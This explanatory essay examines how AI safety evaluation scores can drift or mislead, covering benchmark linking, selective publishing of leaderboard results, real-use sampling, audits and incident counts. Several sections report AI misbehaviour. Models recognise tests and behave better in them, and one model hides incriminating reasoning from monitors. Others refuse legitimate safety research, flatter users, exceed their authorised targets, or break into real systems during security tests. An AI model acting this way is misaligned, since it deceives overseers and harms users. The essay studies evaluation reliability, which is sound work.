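Removing questions that seem to have drifted carries the same risk. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, ten of them about self-harm. New models still answer 90% of the others safely, but their rate on the ten falls from 90% to 50%, which lowers the total from 90% to 86%. A statistical check would flag those ten questions because they had become harder relative to the rest. An evaluator who dropped them would restore the score to 90% and miss a serious problem. The check shows that something about those questions has changed, but someone has to read the answers to find out what.

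Even a careful link assumes that both versions measure the same thing. In the worked example, an evaluator can test this by leaving out one older model and predicting its score from the rest. A link based on the other four models predicts that model C would score 77.3% on the old version, but it actually scored 74%. An error of that size is tolerable if the evaluator reports it. But this check covers only models like the ones used for linking. Suppose that A to E are all about as safe in other languages as in English, while F is safe only in English. If the old version used many languages and the new one is mostly in English, F's linked score will be far too high, and the standard error will not reflect this. The evaluator could detect the problem by running F on the old version as well, so there is good reason to keep that version in use for at least one more round of new models.

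Evaluators can also make a decline harder to hide, even from themselves, by choosing the linking method before they see the new model's score and publishing the unadjusted scores alongside the adjusted ones. These precautions don't show whether the standard itself has slipped. *One Approach to Detecting the Invariance of Proficiency Standards Over Time*, a study of educational tests, notes that such a slip is difficult to detect from a test's own scores but feasible to detect by comparison with a second test whose standard has not moved. Researchers who compared American states' high-stakes tests with NAEP in this way found that gains on the state tests tended not to appear on NAEP.

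## What can a safety score be checked against outside the test?

The CDC published its own count of doctor visits every week, so anyone could see how far off Google's estimates were. The CDC's count had faults, and later reports revised it, but Google had no part in producing it. Most AI safety scores have no independent figure to compare them with. If a company reports that its chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests, no agency publishes a weekly count of how often the chatbot gives harmful help to real users. An evaluator can rescore saved answers or repeat the test to check that the results are consistent, but neither shows whether the score still reflects behaviour outside the test. That relation can weaken because developers and models both respond to tests.

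### How developers respond to a test

A developer can train a model on material that resembles the test. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave in other ways. Further safety training on chat-style requests made the model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks on its own as an agent. Someone who saw only the chat scores would have thought the training had solved the problem.

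A test can also favour newer models even if no model was trained on it, because developers often build tests from requests that earlier models handled badly. Suppose an old model and a new one each give unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests, and which requests one fails on is unrelated to which the other fails on. On a test of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%, although the two are equally safe overall.

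OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, acknowledges this effect in a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. Attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score worse. To check that Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had not been used in Astra's training. OpenAI also built a new test after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The improvement is large, but a test modelled on a known failure mainly measures whether the developer has fixed that failure.

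Developers can also choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare unnamed models. It found that companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

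The best of several scores is usually too high, because the winner is partly lucky. If equally good versions have measured scores that scatter around their true score in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

true score + c × σ

where c is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Singh and colleagues and the site's operators disagreed about how large this effect is on the Arena. The paper's simulation does not settle it, since one passage gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions and another gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had picked the spread of scores arbitrarily. The operators' own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new visitors vote.

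An experiment on LMArena gives each side some support. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. LMArena correctly replied that the scores were within each other's margin of error, but a company that published only the higher score would have moved ahead of four other models by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and any real difference between them would persist as more votes came in. It might mean that one version was better, or only that it suited the site's visitors. Meta's Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference, and LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clear.

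New votes can correct a rating that starts too high, but a published safety score usually gets no such correction. Suppose a developer tests ten equally safe versions of a model, and each measured refusal rate has a standard error of one point. The highest of the ten rates will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and it will stay too high unless someone tests that version again.

### Models that recognise a test

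A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test, and current models are good at telling. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in tests and in real ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as a test or real use, and monitors read the original model's reasoning. These are the results for tests of alignment, which check whether a model pursues goals that its developer did not intend:

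| | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in a test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning turns to grading or oversight | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy recognised tests largely by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. It recognised private tests as easily as public ones, so keeping a test private may stop developers from training on it but does not stop a model from recognising it.

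The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that what a model writes about tests can be a poor guide to what it can recognise. Anthropic published the institute's findings in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test during the test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
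| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was much less likely than its predecessors to mention that it was being tested, but more likely to recognise a test when asked. An evaluator who only searched the model's reasoning for such remarks would have wrongly concluded that it was worse at recognising tests.

By contrast, Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming, declined to give a formal assessment of the same model. It received early versions on 24 and 26 January 2026 and found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model's output often mentioned that it was in a test. Apollo decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their joint summary that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

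More recent figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a spoken awareness rate of roughly 9% in one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7. According to Forkast, Apollo found awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison by giving 12 models transcripts from the same collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real use ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the newest model did best.

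This measure can drift as well. Li and colleagues found that every judge model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than those with other models. Which model took part in the real conversations explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings, and changing the mix of models could reorder the ranking. An evaluator who updates the collection could therefore conclude that models have become better or worse at recognising tests when only the transcripts have changed.

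Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which this had at most small effects on open models' answers. Kaplan found no sign that recognition had affected his results, since the questions that looked most like tests drifted as much as the others, but he could not rule it out.

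If recognition affects behaviour, it can change a score just as a new judge can. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations and unrecognised tests, but in only 1% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. If the next version recognises 95%, the measured rate falls to 1.2%, and the model looks a third safer although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. *The Evaluation Differential* raises this possibility about OpenAI's training against scheming, which reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation.

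Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, because a model may conclude that its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that the systems were real.

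### How far this resembles red team dynamics

When a company trains on test questions or hides its worse scores, that is a clear case of red team dynamics, in which those being measured deliberately manipulate the data.

The comparison is weaker in one respect. A political campaign that manipulates Twitter's trending topics does not run Twitter, whereas an AI developer runs the platform and often writes the test. One update can therefore be both a change to the platform (blue team dynamics) and an attempt to raise the score (red team dynamics). The update may also be desirable. If training against jailbreaks makes a model refuse new kinds of jailbreak, its higher score is correct. The developer's motive matters less than whether the improvement extends to situations outside the test.

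A model that recognizes a test fits the comparison even less well, because it need not intend to deceive. It may have learned in training to answer exam-style questions carefully. Rules such as publishing every score would restrain a company that wants to look good, but they would not change how a model responds to the format of a question.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A safety check can also fail without anyone gaming it. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

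OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the release. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not checking for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

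The A/B test was not an independent check, because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also lists among its A/B test metrics. If training makes a model better at winning approval, a test that measures approval will show an improvement even if the answers are no better for users. OpenAI thinks that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

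By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout was complete, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and restored the earlier version of the model over the following day or so. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to announce subtle updates. The new tests should help with the next sycophantic model, but the testers' unease had been useful because it did not depend on anyone having named the problem in advance.

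### Sampling real use

The closest equivalent to the CDC's figure would be a regular count of harmful behaviour in a random sample of real conversations. OpenAI has tried something similar to check its forecasts. To make the forecasts, Williams and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model's users, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and an AI grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

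This allowed a direct comparison between a conventional safety test and real use. OpenAI's test of challenging prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. Williams and colleagues looked at the 13 cases in which the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The test correctly indicated whether the rate rose or fell in 7 of them, while the simulation was right in 12. With so few cases, the test's true success rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%, so OpenAI's data don't show whether it is better than chance.

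Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the one release where the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, the simulation did better than the test in 6 of 9 categories. But overall it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, a baseline that was also hard to beat for flu. The simulation came closer than that baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate really changed.

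The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the one that serves users. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

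The real rates are a better reference than any test score but a weaker one than the CDC's count. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking both before and after the release, so anything it fails to detect would lower both the forecast and the "real" rate. Detecting deception also depends on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The rate of detected deception could therefore fall even if the model deceived users as often as before.

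The sample can change too. It left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attachments, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If a new privacy setting led cautious users to opt out, the measured rate could shift even if nobody's conversations had changed. Even within the life of one model, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. The researchers mention updates to the system prompt as a possible reason. A single figure for "GPT-5.4 in real use" is therefore an average over a system that was still changing.

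Random samples also miss rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 90% chance of containing none.

A more basic difference from flu is that only the company holds the conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of cases, the simulation using WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Its forecasts of the rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to show when a company's claims are very inaccurate, but not to detect a modest decline.

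User ratings are easier to collect but make a poor substitute. In the GPT-4o episode, users judged the model too favourably. Over longer periods, ratings can become too unfavourable. Chen and colleagues warn that companies that monitor ratings for signs of a bad release could mistake users' rising standards for a worse product.

### Audits

An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to want a good score, but usually sees the model briefly and through tests. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no sabotage of safety research, but cautioned that the model might do so extremely rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it.

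The institute and Anthropic each measured how often that model refused to help with legitimate AI safety research. The institute found a refusal rate of 26%, down from 60% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic found a rate of 14%, down from around 60% for the earlier models. Both found that refusals had become much less common, which is good evidence of a real change. But the institute's rate was almost twice Anthropic's, which shows how much such results depend on who does the testing. Switching testers between releases could therefore distort a trend just as switching judges can.

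Missing audits can also bias a series of audits. Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. If auditors tend to withdraw when models recognise their tests, the published assessments will mostly cover models that don't recognise them, and the record will look more reliable than it is.

### Incident reports

Incidents are evidence from outside the intended test and can change a conclusion that test scores supported. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

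New laws will make such reports more regular. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for developers of large frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Because these reports are legally required, companies will have less freedom to choose which failures they disclose to the authorities.

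The number of incident reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that companies notice and report. Suppose 200 incidents happen in one year and companies report 10% of them, or 20. The next year a new law takes effect, incidents fall to 150, and companies report 40%, or 60. Reports have tripled, although incidents have fallen by a quarter. The count could also rise because a company's revenue passes the $500 million threshold, or because more people use its models. A shorter deadline may add early reports of events that a company would have ruled out after a longer investigation.

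Better monitoring has the same effect. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misaligned behaviour, and will probably find cases it would have missed with earlier models. Comparing raw counts could then make Astra look worse than its predecessors because OpenAI was watching it more closely.

Records of software flaws show how large such an effect can be. Clubic's November 2026 article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, which has made flaws much easier to find. Many of these flaws must have been in the software for years, so the count does not show that programs became twice as dangerous.

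Part of the increase may still be real. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share held in both years, the number of recorded flaws that attackers exploited also roughly doubled, but we can't tell from the total whether attacks became more common or more of the exploited flaws reached the list. For AI incidents, it would help to record whether a user, an automated monitor or an outside researcher found each problem. If a company extended its monitoring and only the monitor's reports increased, better detection would be the likelier explanation. If reports from users rose at the same rate while use stayed level, a real increase would be more likely.
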